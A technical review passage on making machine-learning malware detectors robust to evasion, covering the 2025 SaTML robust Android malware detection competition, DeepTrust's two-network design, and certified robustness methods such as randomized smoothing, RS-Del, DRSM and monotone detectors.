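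They also warn against relying on repeated runs to cancel out chance. Two runs of the same training with the same budget gave different F1 scores, and repeating about 1,000 trainings many times is impractical, so they fixed the random seed instead. This makes a result reproducible but does not show how much it would change with another seed. The tree's robustness was 58.1%, 18.8% and 49.2% at neighbouring budgets, and these differences might come from the budget or from chance in single runs.

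The last assumption is that an altered app is realistic if it still works, even if preprocessing would remove the changes. Pierazzi and colleagues had criticised the manifest additions in Grosse and colleagues' experiments because a simple check for unused permissions can remove some of them.

### What the experiments did not test

The attacks that Rubik calls realistic may produce apps that don't work. Bostani and colleagues executed no malicious code, so they did not check this, and tests by Scano and colleagues suggest that many transplanted apps are broken. Counting broken apps as evasions makes the hardened detectors look weaker than they are.

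The shared budget has the opposite effect. The test attacks made no more changes than the detector had been trained against, but a real attacker could make more. A budget large enough to evade a plain detector may also be too small to evade a hardened one.

Bostani and colleagues designed their data to limit temporal drift, so the scores do not show how long the protection lasts on newer apps. They tested only yes/no features, and they ran the experiments with realistic training samples only on DREBIN20 because those samples take so long to make. In *How to train your antivirus*, Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial training does not apply without adaptation to a commercial antivirus company's detector that uses reports of what a program did while running.

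The study does not include a random forest, although McFadden and colleagues later hardened one with little loss of clean performance. Bostani and colleagues estimate that adding one classifier or feature list would raise the number of models from about 1,000 to 1,500, and that training and testing them could take more than a year.

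## The 2025 robust Android malware detection competition

In the Rubik study, one team built, trained and attacked every detector. In a competition, the organisers choose the data and the attacks, and other researchers supply the detectors. ELSA (the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI), an EU research project, held such a competition in April 2025 at SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. DeepTrust, which queries two adversarially trained networks in a fixed order, won the feature-space track.

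### Rules and data

Teams could enter any of three tracks:

| Track | Test | Ranking | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature space | Malware vectors with up to 25, 50 or 100 changed features | Detection rate at 100 changes | At most 1% |
| Problem space | Malware whose app files the attack had modified | Detection rate after the attack | At most 1% |
| Temporal drift | Unmodified apps from four later periods | F1 score over time | No limit |

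All detectors trained on the same 75,000 apps, 7,500 of them malicious, with 25,000 apps from each year from 2017 to 2019. The two attack tracks used 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from January 2020 to June 2022, so scores on these tracks reflect drift as well as evasion. An app counted as malicious if at least ten scanners on VirusTotal flagged it and as benign if none did. ELSA left out apps flagged by one to nine scanners, which removed the most doubtful cases and probably made the task easier than real screening.

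In the feature-space track, each app was a vector of yes/no Drebin features, and entrants could use all 1,461,078 or a subset. The rules banned signatures, lists of known apps and any feature that requires running the app.

Entrants downloaded the test apps, ran the organisers' attack code themselves and uploaded a verdict and a score for each app. They also had to provide their code, and the organisers could repeat any evaluation. This makes results reproducible, but it can't rule out that an entrant adjusted a detector after seeing its test scores.

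### Two entries designed for change over time

The organisers supplied Drebin and Sec-SVM as baselines. Besides DeepTrust, the feature-space ranking contains two further methods, SVM-CB and C-PCT. Two of the four organisers, Pintor and Biggio, had helped to develop SVM-CB and C-PCT, so DeepTrust had few competitors. Neither of these two methods was meant to stop evasion.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, proposed SVM-CB (SVM with custom bounds) to slow temporal drift. A linear detector's average score for malware changes over time at a rate of about

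$$\sum_j w_j m_j$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $m_j$ is the monthly change in the share of malware that contains it. If a feature has a weight of −0.5 and its share in malware grows by two percentage points a month, it lowers the average score by 0.01 a month. In a detector trained on apps from 2014, roughly 100 features caused most of the decline, and after ten months the average malware score was below the threshold.

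SVM-CB caps the weights of the most harmful features, and the competition versions capped 100 of them. Unlike Sec-SVM, which caps every weight, it leaves an attacker many uncapped features to exploit.

C-PCT uses a training method from Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*. They studied detectors that learn from each new batch of apps without retraining on all the old ones. After such an update, a detector can miss malware that it used to catch, even if its average performance has improved. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

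$$\lambda\sum_i\Big[1+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}\big(f_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i\big)\Big]\cdot\tfrac12\big\|f(x_i)-f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

Training penalizes every difference between the new model $f$'s output and the old model's, and the penalty is 1.5 times as large for apps that the old model classified correctly. On the competition's training apps, the penalty cut the share of malware lost in an update from 3.17% to 1.05%, with almost no change in the detection rate.

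### How DeepTrust reaches a verdict

*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes two networks, each with three hidden layers of 256, 32 and 256 units. The stronger network was trained on vectors with up to 100 changed features, and the weaker one on vectors with up to 75.

Adversarial training is usually slow because the attack needs several passes through the network for each weight update. DeepTrust's training adapts a faster method that repeats each batch of apps several times. Each pass computes gradients for both the weights and the features, so it can be used to update both the network and the attack. The attack switches the features with the largest gradients fully on or off, and removes only features that a real attacker could remove. The stronger network trained on each batch ten times and the weaker one twice.

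The stronger network also trained on softened labels, which discourage extreme confidence. Each softened label is the average of the true label (1 for malware, 0 for benign) and the probability of malware that a random forest assigns to the app. A malicious app that the forest rates at 0.8 therefore gets the label 0.9.

For each app, DeepTrust proceeds in this order:

1. If the stronger network's score is at least 0.78, DeepTrust returns that score and flags the app.
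2. If not, and the weaker network's score is at least 0.5, DeepTrust returns the weaker network's score and flags the app.
3. If both tests fail, an isolation forest, which has learned what benign apps look like inside the weaker network, gives its own score. At 0.5 or more, which presumably means that the app resembles benign ones, DeepTrust accepts the weaker network's benign verdict.
4. In all remaining cases the stronger network decides after all, now with a threshold of 0.5.

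DeepTrust applies a separate threshold to each network's score instead of averaging the scores. An app passes as benign only if the weaker network scores it below 0.5 and the stronger one below 0.78. In step 4, the stronger network must also score it below 0.5.

### Detection in the feature-space track

The table gives the detection rate at each perturbation budget. The first five detectors took part in the competition, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested the others with the same attack.

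| Detector | False positive rate | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary network | 0.38% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
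| DeepTrust's weaker network alone | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepTrust's stronger network alone | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| Random forest | 0.40% | 54.4% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.12% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 100 changes, DeepTrust caught 249 of the 1,250 malicious apps and Sec-SVM caught 68. This is a 266% improvement, as Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report, but DeepTrust still missed three quarters of the malware it had detected before the attack.

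The ordinary network had no robust training, yet its results were within nine apps of Sec-SVM's at every budget, and its false positive rate was slightly lower. On this test, capping the weights of a linear detector gained nothing over using an ordinary network. One possible reason is that a network squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. When the network confidently flags an app, changing a few features may barely move the score, so an attack that searches by score gets little guidance. Nonlinearity alone does not protect a detector, since XGBoost is also nonlinear and it collapsed.

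DeepTrust's stronger network did better than the whole system at 25 changes, but it wrongly flagged 85 of the 5,000 benign apps, over the limit of 50 (1%). The whole system flagged 49, just under the limit, which suggests that the team tuned the thresholds on these apps. Its underlying false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.3%, so it might well have exceeded the limit on a fresh sample.

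The cap also lets detectors have different false positive rates. DeepTrust's rate was close to the cap and Sec-SVM's was less than half of it, so Sec-SVM would have caught somewhat more attacked malware with a lower threshold. The organisers' scores do not show how much more. The gain is unlikely to close a gap of 28 percentage points at 25 changes, but a comparison at equal false positive rates would have shown whether it does.

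### What a second network adds

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute DeepTrust's robustness to its networks representing apps differently, so that changes that fool one tend not to fool the other. They tested this by pairing the ordinary network with each of four differently trained ones, using a simplified order. The robust network answers first if its score is at least 0.75. Otherwise, the ordinary network answers if its score is at least 0.5, and if it isn't, the robust network answers.

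With a final threshold of 0.5, the three-step procedure flags an app exactly when at least one of the two networks scores it at 0.5 or more. The pair therefore raises at least as many false alarms as either network would alone.

One published result breaks this rule. A network trained with up to 100 changes wrongly flagged 1.56% of benign apps when used alone and 1.20% when paired. Another, trained with up to 75 changes, went from 1.06% to 1.66%. The paper probably swapped the two paired results, since exchanging them removes the contradiction and is consistent with the other figures.

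After the exchange, pairing improved detection for all four networks at every budget while adding at most 0.14 percentage points of false alarms. The gains were modest:

| Network paired with the ordinary one | Correlation of scores with the ordinary network | 25 changes, alone → paired | 50 changes, alone → paired | 100 changes, alone → paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with up to 75 changes | 0.82 | 31.4% → 37.1% | 17.3% → 21.1% | 10.0% → 10.4% |
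| Trained with up to 100 changes | 0.87 | 37.7% → 40.1% | 17.6% → 19.5% | 9.6% → 10.6% |
| Softened labels, 40% from the forest | 0.93 | 16.4% → 22.2% | 10.6% → 14.6% | 6.6% → 7.2% |
| Softened labels, 20% from the forest | 0.97 | 20.6% → 23.4% | 14.4% → 15.9% | 5.8% → 6.6% |

The least correlated pair of networks gained about as much as the pair with a correlation of 0.93. If the gain came from differences between the networks, the least correlated pair should have gained the most, so the experiment supports using a second network but hardly explains why it helps. Adversarial training helped more, roughly doubling the ordinary network's detection rate at 25 changes.

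Averaging the two scores did worse. With the network trained on up to 75 changes, the average caught 21.3% of malware at 25 changes, compared with 31.4% for that network alone. Averaging also halved the false positive rate, from 1.06% to 0.52%, which may explain part of the drop in detection.

The training settings did not transfer well between networks. In these experiments, repeating each batch ten times with 75 or 100 changes could push the detection rate on unmodified malware below 50%, and softening the labels by more than 20% lowered robustness. DeepTrust's stronger network works with ten repeats, 100 changes and 50% softening, apparently because its structure and other settings differ. Bostani and colleagues had found the same kind of dependence on the network in Rubik.

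### An attack that did not account for switching

The attack in the feature-space track was a general-purpose search that proposed changes to an app's features and kept those that lowered the detector's score. ELSA describes the attacker as knowing the model, but the version that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues document used only the scores. They describe no variant for a detector that switches between networks, and every entrant ran the same supplied code.

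Switching between networks can mislead such a search. Suppose the stronger network scores an app at 0.80 and the weaker one at 0.95. DeepTrust returns 0.80. A useful change then lowers the stronger network's score to 0.77, which is below its limit of 0.78, so DeepTrust returns the weaker network's score of 0.95 instead. The app is now closer to evasion but its score has gone up, so a search for low scores may discard the change.

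Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues see this unpredictability as part of the defence. It hinders an attacker who sees only the final score and does not know how DeepTrust works. But the researchers have published the design and its thresholds, so an informed attacker can allow for the jump. Measuring DeepTrust's robustness would require an attack that takes both networks into account, and nobody appears to have published one as of December 2026.

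Every feature vector that fools DeepTrust must also fool its weaker network, so DeepTrust cannot be easier to evade than that network. The competition's attack reduced the weaker network's detection rate to 4.3% at 100 changes, and a better attack might reduce it further. Under the strongest possible attack with 100 changes, DeepTrust's detection rate is therefore at least the weaker network's, which is itself at most 4.3%, and at most the measured 19.9%. The measured rate could fall under a stronger attack, as PAD's measured robustness did when others attacked it harder.

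The organisers' attack may have missed possible evasions even against the simplest detectors. At 25 changes, Sec-SVM still detected 15% of the malware, whereas the white-box attack of Scano and colleagues evaded Sec-SVM every time with an average of 6.2 changes. Scano and colleagues used different apps and a different version of Sec-SVM, so the comparison is only suggestive. For a linear detector, the worst change can be computed exactly, and the organisers could have checked their attack against it.

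The ranking shows which detectors held up against one black-box search while raising few false alarms on apps newer than the training data. Few earlier studies controlled all of these conditions at once. The ranking cannot show how the detectors would compare against attackers who adapt to each of them, because a search that works well against a linear score may work poorly against a switching system. According to ELSA's own research agenda, empirical tests tend to overestimate robustness and sometimes fail without anyone noticing.

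### Modified apps

In the problem-space track, the attacker modified the app files and knew neither the model nor its features. The attacker again used the detector's score to guide the search, which was limited to modifications that the editing tool had applied to the app without build errors. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested DeepTrust this way but did not enter it in the track.

| Detector | Detection rate without attack | Detection rate after attack | Attack success rate |
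|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust (outside the competition) | 78.3% | 77.7% | 0.8% |
| C-PCT | 59.2% | 35.8% | 39.5% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.9% | 93.5% |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 3.8% | 95.1% |

After the attack, DeepTrust missed eight of the 979 apps it had previously detected. Its detection rate was then 117% higher than that of C-PCT, the official winner. The introduction to *DeepTrust* gives the margin as 217%, but that is the ratio of the two rates, not the increase.

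In feature space, the same limit of 100 feature changes had reduced the number of apps DeepTrust detected by 730. The attack's weakness probably explains part of this difference. Each attempt meant building and analysing a new app, so the search took far more computation than one that edits vectors, and the switching could mislead it here too. Many changes that are possible in feature space also can't be made to real apps.

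C-PCT's second place is surprising, because it was designed to keep updates consistent and lost almost all its detections in feature space. It kept about 60% when the attack modified app files, which suggests that this attack was particularly ineffective against neural networks. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues used an ordinary network as a control in the feature-space experiments but report no problem-space result for one, so it is unclear how much of DeepTrust's 77.7% comes from its training and its two networks.

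It is also uncertain how many of the modified apps still worked. Building without errors is a weaker test than the one Scano and colleagues applied. If some of the evasive apps were broken, the linear detectors were less vulnerable than the table suggests.

### Newer apps without an attack

The drift track used four test sets from 2020 to mid-2022. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues give 25,000 apps per set and ELSA gives 12,500 per half-year. Both are correct if each set spans two consecutive half-years, in which case neighbouring sets share half their apps. The ranking uses the area under time, an average of the F1 scores $F_1$ to $F_4$ from the four rounds:

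$$\text{AUT}=\frac13\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{F_k+F_{k+1}}{2}$$

| Detector | Area under time |
|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.793 |
| DeepTrust | 0.782 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB, two versions | 0.760 and 0.759 |
| Drebin with a reduced feature list | 0.687 |
| C-PCT | 0.616 |

Drebin came first although it had the worst detection rate of any entrant under the strongest feature-space attack. Robust training lowered the scores of DeepTrust and Sec-SVM only slightly, but each score is a single figure with no measure of variation between training runs, so a gap of 0.01 may be due to chance. This track also had no limit on false positives.

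SVM-CB was designed to slow the plain SVM's decline in performance over time, but it did not beat the plain SVM in the competition. It had shown an advantage in an earlier evaluation, which trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following two years. The features that weaken a detector over one period are not necessarily the ones that weaken it later, and the competition tested apps up to two and a half years newer than the training data.

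A simpler explanation for C-PCT's last place may be its small, old feature set. In Ghiani and colleagues' own experiments, the network used 4,714 features selected from the first three months of 2017. If the competition entry kept that list, it could not recognise strings that became common later. Drebin also did much worse with fewer features, though the published ranking does not include how they were selected.

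ELSA designed the tracks partly to find out whether robustness to evasion also slows the decline in detectors' performance as real apps change. There is no sign of this in the scores. Sec-SVM withstood the feature-space attack better than Drebin but did slightly worse on newer apps. C-PCT ranked second on modified apps and last on newer ones.

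## Certificates for a limited number of changes

A test like the competition's gives only an upper limit on a detector's robustness, while a certificate gives a lower limit. No attack that stays within a stated number of changes can push detection below the certified rate. For a linear detector such as Sec-SVM, the calculation only requires dividing the app's score by the largest weight. A deep network is harder to certify because the effect of one change depends on what else the app contains.

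### Bounds on the network's output

One method sends ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) call it interval bound propagation in *Position*, a critical review of certified robustness. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum, so an attacker who may switch ten features can move that sum by at most the sum of its ten largest relevant weights. This gives every unit a lowest and a highest possible value, and each later layer computes its own ranges from those of the layer before. If the lowest possible malware score still reaches the threshold, no choice of ten features evades the detector.

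The ranges are often much too wide because the method computes the worst case for each unit separately. Suppose two units always compute the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the output subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0, but the computed range is −1 to 1. Convex relaxation accounts for some of these links between units and usually gives narrower ranges. According to Cullen and colleagues, both methods take too much time and memory for complex networks or high-dimensional inputs, and both need special training to keep the ranges narrow.

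A Lipschitz limit is a number $K$ such that changing the input by one unit never moves the score by more than $K$. It takes the place of the largest weight in Sec-SVM's certificate. The simplest way to estimate $K$ for a deep network is to multiply the limits of all its layers, but the product is usually far larger than the largest score change that a one-unit input change can cause. Some designers therefore build layers whose limits are small by construction, which restricts the kinds of network they can use.

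### A certificate in one direction

A certificate only has to cover changes that make malware look benign. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, use this asymmetry to get a certificate without tracing ranges through the network. Their classifier first applies a simple transformation $\varphi$ with a known Lipschitz limit, then a convex network $g$, and reports malware if $g(\varphi(x))$ is above zero. For a sample $x$ that it flags, the verdict holds for every change $\delta$ with

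$$\|\delta\| < \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{\text{Lip}(\varphi)\,\|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_*}$$

Here $\nabla g$ is the gradient of the network at the sample, $\text{Lip}(\varphi)$ is the limit for the transformation, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm from the linear case.

The formula works because a convex function never falls below its tangent, so the slope at the original sample limits how far the score can drop. Without the transformation, and with the size of a change measured as the sum of absolute changes, the radius is the score divided by the steepest slope for any single feature. Sec-SVM's bound is the special case in which the slopes are the same at every point. The formula gives no guarantee for benign verdicts, because a convex score can rise much faster than its tangent, but an attacker has no reason to raise the score.

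Without the transformation, the region that the detector classifies as benign must be convex, so any mixture of two benign inputs also counts as benign. With yes/no features, a convex region can still contain every benign training app and exclude every malicious one with a different vector, because no vector of zeros and ones is a mixture of other such vectors. Training may fail to find such a region, however. Pfrommer and colleagues showed that a convex network can perfectly fit their training photographs of cats and dogs, but the one they trained without the transformation reached only 73.4% training accuracy.

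Pfrommer and colleagues tested their convex network on Malimg, a collection of malicious files converted to greyscale images of 512 by 512 pixels, with one byte per pixel. The task was to recognise one malware family, Allaple.A, rather than to separate malware from benign programs. The network reached 97.9% accuracy without an attack, against 97.7 to 98.6% for the other certified methods. Its certified radii, counted in changed bytes, were about a hundred times larger than those of randomised smoothing, the method described next. Each certificate took about three milliseconds, compared with almost two minutes for smoothing. They call the malware result mainly illustrative, because reordering unrelated instructions can change very many bytes.

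PAD's adversary detector is convex too, but Li and colleagues did not use it to certify individual apps.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box and builds a new classifier from many of its verdicts. The version by Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, comes closest to the Android problem, because it limits how many inputs the attacker changes and ignores the size of each change. It classifies an input in five steps:

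1. Keep a random set of $k$ features and hide the rest. A hidden feature gets its own marker, so that the network can tell "unknown" from "absent".
2. Classify this copy with a network that has trained on copies of the same kind.
3. Repeat with new random sets, and take the class with the most votes as the verdict.
4. Draw a new and larger batch of copies and count the votes for that class again. From the count, compute a lower confidence limit on the share it would get if every possible copy voted.
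5. Turn this limit into a certified radius.

Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies to choose the class and another 10,000 to bound its share of the vote with 95% confidence. The second batch must be new because a class that won the first batch partly by luck would have an inflated share of the vote there.

The last step depends on a simple observation. If an attacker changes $r$ of $d$ features, a copy that hides all $r$ of them is identical for the original and the altered input and gets the same vote. Only copies that keep at least one changed feature can vote differently, and their share is

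$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

The attacker can therefore lower the winning class's share by at most $\Delta$. With two classes, the verdict is certain to hold if the lower limit from step 4 is above $0.5+\Delta$.

The next table applies the formula to an imaginary detector that keeps 100 of 10,000 features. The numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not results for any Android detector.

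| Changed features | Copies that keep at least one of them | Share of the vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 59.6% |
| 25 | 22.2% | 72.2% |
| 50 | 39.6% | 89.6% |
| 68 | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| 69 | 50.1% | impossible |

Even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than 68 changes. The number of certified changes also depends on how many copies vote. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies vote for malware, the lower limit is about 89.5%, which certifies 49 changes. If 90 of 100 copies do, the limit is only about 84%, which certifies 40.

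Hiding more features raises the maximum number of changes that can be certified but gives the network less information. On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, Levine and Feizi's classifier was 98.75% accurate when it kept 100 pixels, with a median certified radius of 4 pixels. When it kept 45, the accuracy was 96.7% and the median radius was 8. An attack on the 45-pixel version had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, so that version's median robustness is between 8 and 31 pixels.

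This method would suit Android feature vectors badly because they are so sparse. Suppose a malicious app has 50 of the 10,000 features in the imaginary detector, a typical number. About 60% of its copies then keep none of these 50 and show only absent features. To reach the 89.6% needed for fifty changes, the network would have to classify most of these empty copies as malicious, and it would tend to do the same for benign apps. The certificate also covers removals, so a radius of 50 would include an app with no features, which the detector would also have to flag. A better method for such data would hide present features less often than absent ones, as some smoothing methods for sparse graphs do.

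### RS-Del: certificates for changed bytes

The published certified detectors for executable files work on Windows programs. The results below use certified accuracy, the share of test files that a detector both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, smoothed MalConv, a deep network that reads a program's raw bytes. RS-Del makes each copy by deleting every byte with a fixed probability $p$. Its certificate covers any mixture of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes, with the radius

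$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\mu)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

where $\mu$ is the lower limit on the vote share. The reasoning resembles Levine and Feizi's. All $r$ changed bytes disappear from a copy with probability $p^r$, so the changes can shift the vote by at most $1-p^r$. Insertions make the proof longer because they move every later byte, but the bound is the same.

At the setting that Huang and colleagues recommend, RS-Del deletes 99.5% of the bytes in each copy. The radius then cannot exceed 138 bytes, and certifying 128 bytes requires a vote share of at least 97.4%. On their first dataset, with about 13,900 test files, RS-Del had a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes. Its accuracy without an attack was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary network. The median radius was 137 bytes, one below the maximum, so the deletion rate limits the radius for the typical file and the network's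 confidence hardly matters. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median radius to 688 bytes but cut accuracy to 83.7%.

Surprisingly, a network can judge a program from 0.5% of its bytes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be easy, since clues such as file size and the frequency of each byte value survive heavy deletion. Their results on a larger collection from VirusTotal support this explanation. There, deleting 99% of the bytes gave a median radius of 68 bytes and lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%, compared with a drop of less than one point on the first dataset.

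Huang and colleagues also shifted RS-Del's protection towards malware by changing the share of votes that each class needs. This raised the median radius for malicious files to 578 bytes and lowered it for benign files to 10 bytes. The error rates hardly changed, at 0.5% false positives and about 7% missed malware. But smoothing is slow. Certifying the test set at a lower deletion rate took 65 hours of computing time, while the ordinary network classified it in five minutes.

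### DRSM: certificates for one block

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removed the randomness, so its certificate needs no confidence level. The detector splits the first two megabytes of a program into equal windows, classifies each window with MalConv and takes a majority vote. An attacker who changes one contiguous block no longer than a window can affect at most two windows. Turning two votes from malicious to benign cuts the lead by four, so a malicious file is still detected if "malicious" leads by at least four votes.

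| Windows | Longest block covered | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.2% |
| 8 | about 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% |
| 16 | about 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.17% |
| 24 | about 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% |

The ordinary network had an accuracy of 98.61%. More windows seem to give better certificates, but part of the gain comes from certifying against shorter blocks. With four windows, a benign file can never have the lead the rule requires, so all the files in the 12.2% are malicious. Small files are also hard to certify, because the vote does not count empty windows. Saha and colleagues give a range of 37 to 64% for a 200 KB block. The 64% cannot be right if the table is, because no setting in the table certifies more than 53.97%, even for shorter blocks.

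DRSM's 256 KB block is about two thousand times as long as RS-Del's 128 bytes, but the two certificates cover different attacks. Changing one byte in each of eight distant places is well within RS-Del's radius but outside DRSM's guarantee. In tests, DRSM still resisted some attacks that make scattered changes. An attack that moves pieces of code around the file evaded the ordinary network 89.5% of the time and the versions of DRSM at most about 42% of the time. Saha and colleagues did not test an attacker who deliberately alters every window.

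### The April 2026 detector

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to extracted features, so its detector is the closest of the three to the Android designs. The detector extracts 2,381 features from each Windows file and sorts them into groups of about 50. It then makes 50 copies of the features, and in each copy it sets 20% of the groups to zero and adds random noise to 10% of the remaining features. It takes a majority vote over the copies and computes a lower limit on the vote share with the Wilson score interval, a standard approximation for proportions. A formula turns this limit into a radius, described in the abstract as a "formal certificate".

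The Wilson interval is only a small part of the problem. When 50 copies vote unanimously, its lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 84%, which is more cautious than the exact 87%. In close votes, the limit can be slightly too high. Used as a one-sided limit, it barely accepts 36 votes out of 50, although a model whose votes are equally likely to go either way gets at least that many 0.13% of the time, more than the permitted 0.1%. An exact binomial limit would remove this error.

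The radius formula is the serious fault. It is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $p$ is the lower limit on the vote share, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The proof behind it assumes Gaussian noise on every input value. In this detector, 72% of the features reach the model unaltered in any one copy.

Suppose the model flags a file whenever one particular feature is below 1, and a malicious file has the value 0.99. The model flags every copy in which that feature is unchanged or set to zero, and about half of those in which it has added noise. Malware therefore gets 96% of the votes, or 48 out of 50. With the paper's noise level of 0.3, the formula gives a radius of about 0.23. But if the attacker raises the feature by 0.02, which is well within that radius, about three quarters of the votes turn benign.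 The formula therefore doesn't certify this detector, and its result shouldn't be called "formal".

Giri and colleagues also search for the largest noise level at which the vote still passes. A proof for one noise level doesn't apply to a detector that chooses the level separately for each file, because altering a file might change its level. The search also doesn't find the largest radius, because a vote that barely passes gives a radius close to zero.

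The smoothed model's measured accuracy is 99.81%, compared with 99.75% for the undefended model, but the study reports no certified accuracy. The researchers also tested the models on real malware files altered by a program that rewrites their code. This is a weak test because even the undefended model caught 99.80% of the rewritten files. The smoothed model did better mainly when the researchers added random noise to the features, which resembles its training rather than a search for the worst case.

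### No such certificate for Android features

Giri and colleagues' list of earlier certified malware detectors includes one for PDF files and none for Android. As of December 2026, no team appears to have published a certified radius for a smoothed or deep detector that uses Android features. The bound for linear detectors such as Sec-SVM does apply to Android features. The detector that Herzog and colleagues built on Drebin features resists any number of additions, so it has no radius.

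### What a radius leaves out

These certificates don't cover changes above their limit, and attackers can easily make larger changes to malware. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), padding a program with useless content can change nearly any static feature. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) makes the same objection to RS-Del, since many known attacks exceed its certified radius.

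Huang and colleagues measured how many bytes attacks change. Two attacks on file headers changed a median of 17 and 58 bytes, well within 128 bytes, but succeeded less than 1% of the time against the undefended network. The attacks that worked changed about 17 KB, 35 KB and 2.1 MB. The largest of these copies content from benign programs. A version of RS-Del with a radius of about 22 bytes reduced that attack's success rate from 99% to 54% on one dataset, but on the other the rate rose from 76% to 100%.

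*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates of this kind. It treats stability under small changes as a minimum requirement for models in security, and values certificates because they end the cycle in which new attacks break each new defence. Huang and colleagues add that a larger radius makes attacks that work through many small edits harder. These arguments are stronger for images than for malware, but a radius can still rule out precise attacks. The transplantation attack that Scano and colleagues repaired changed about 27 features per app against Sec-SVM, and the imaginary detector above could certify that many with 74% of the vote. No certificate it could give would cover an attacker who copied three times as much code.

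What a certificate guarantees depends on the unit of its radius as well as the radius's size. Adding code also changes side-effect features, so a few additions can use up all the changes that a certificate for feature vectors covers. The proof also starts after feature extraction, so it cannot cover code that an app decrypts only while running. Cullen and colleagues describe a similar gap, where a proof for one measure of size can fail to cover changes that are small under another.

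A certificate also guarantees that a verdict is stable, whether or not it is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input with a vote share of 75%. It would certify every verdict but could not tell malware from benign apps. A benign verdict can be certified even when the detector has missed malware. A deployed detector also sees only the file that the attacker sends, which the attacker may already have changed enough to get a certified benign verdict. Researchers know the true labels, so certified accuracy can exclude such cases by counting only correct verdicts. Cullen and colleagues advise against showing certificates to outsiders, because an attacker can use the radius to skip changes that cannot alter the verdict.

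The proof also does not cover temporal drift, because a new malware family is not an altered version of a certified app, and retraining the model voids the certificate. Saha and colleagues found that a MalConv network with 98.91% accuracy on its own test data wrongly flagged 12.22% of the benign programs in a newer collection.

Smoothing relies on sampling, so its certificates can be wrong. At 95% confidence, up to one file in twenty may receive a false certificate. The guarantee also applies to the vote over all possible copies, whereas a real detector samples only some of them each time. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that repeatedly evaluating an altered input within the certified radius will eventually produce a wrong verdict. Sampling more copies makes both errors rarer but takes more computing time.

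## Certificates for unlimited additions: monotone detectors

A monotone detector's malware score never falls when an app gains features. If the detector flags an app, it therefore also flags every version made by adding features, however many are added, whereas a certificate with a radius covers only a limited number of additions.

Write $x \le x'$ if app $x'$ has every feature of app $x$, and possibly more. A detector $f$ is monotone if

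$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

A linear detector is monotone if it has no negative weights. The table compares two hypothetical linear detectors that flag an app when its score is at least 0. Features A and B are typical of malware, and C, D and E are typical of benign apps.

| | With negative weights | Without negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of A and B | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.6 |
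| Weights of C, D and E | −0.5 each | 0 each |
| Constant | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Score of malware with A and B | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Score after adding C and D | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Score after adding C, D and E | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Three additions are enough to evade the first detector, and no number of additions evades the second.

Monotone detectors can raise false alarms on benign apps. Suppose a legitimate messaging app has all five features. The detector with negative weights scores it −0.3 and lets it pass, but the monotone detector flags it. Better training cannot solve this, because a monotone detector that flags a malicious app must also flag any benign app that contains all of its features.

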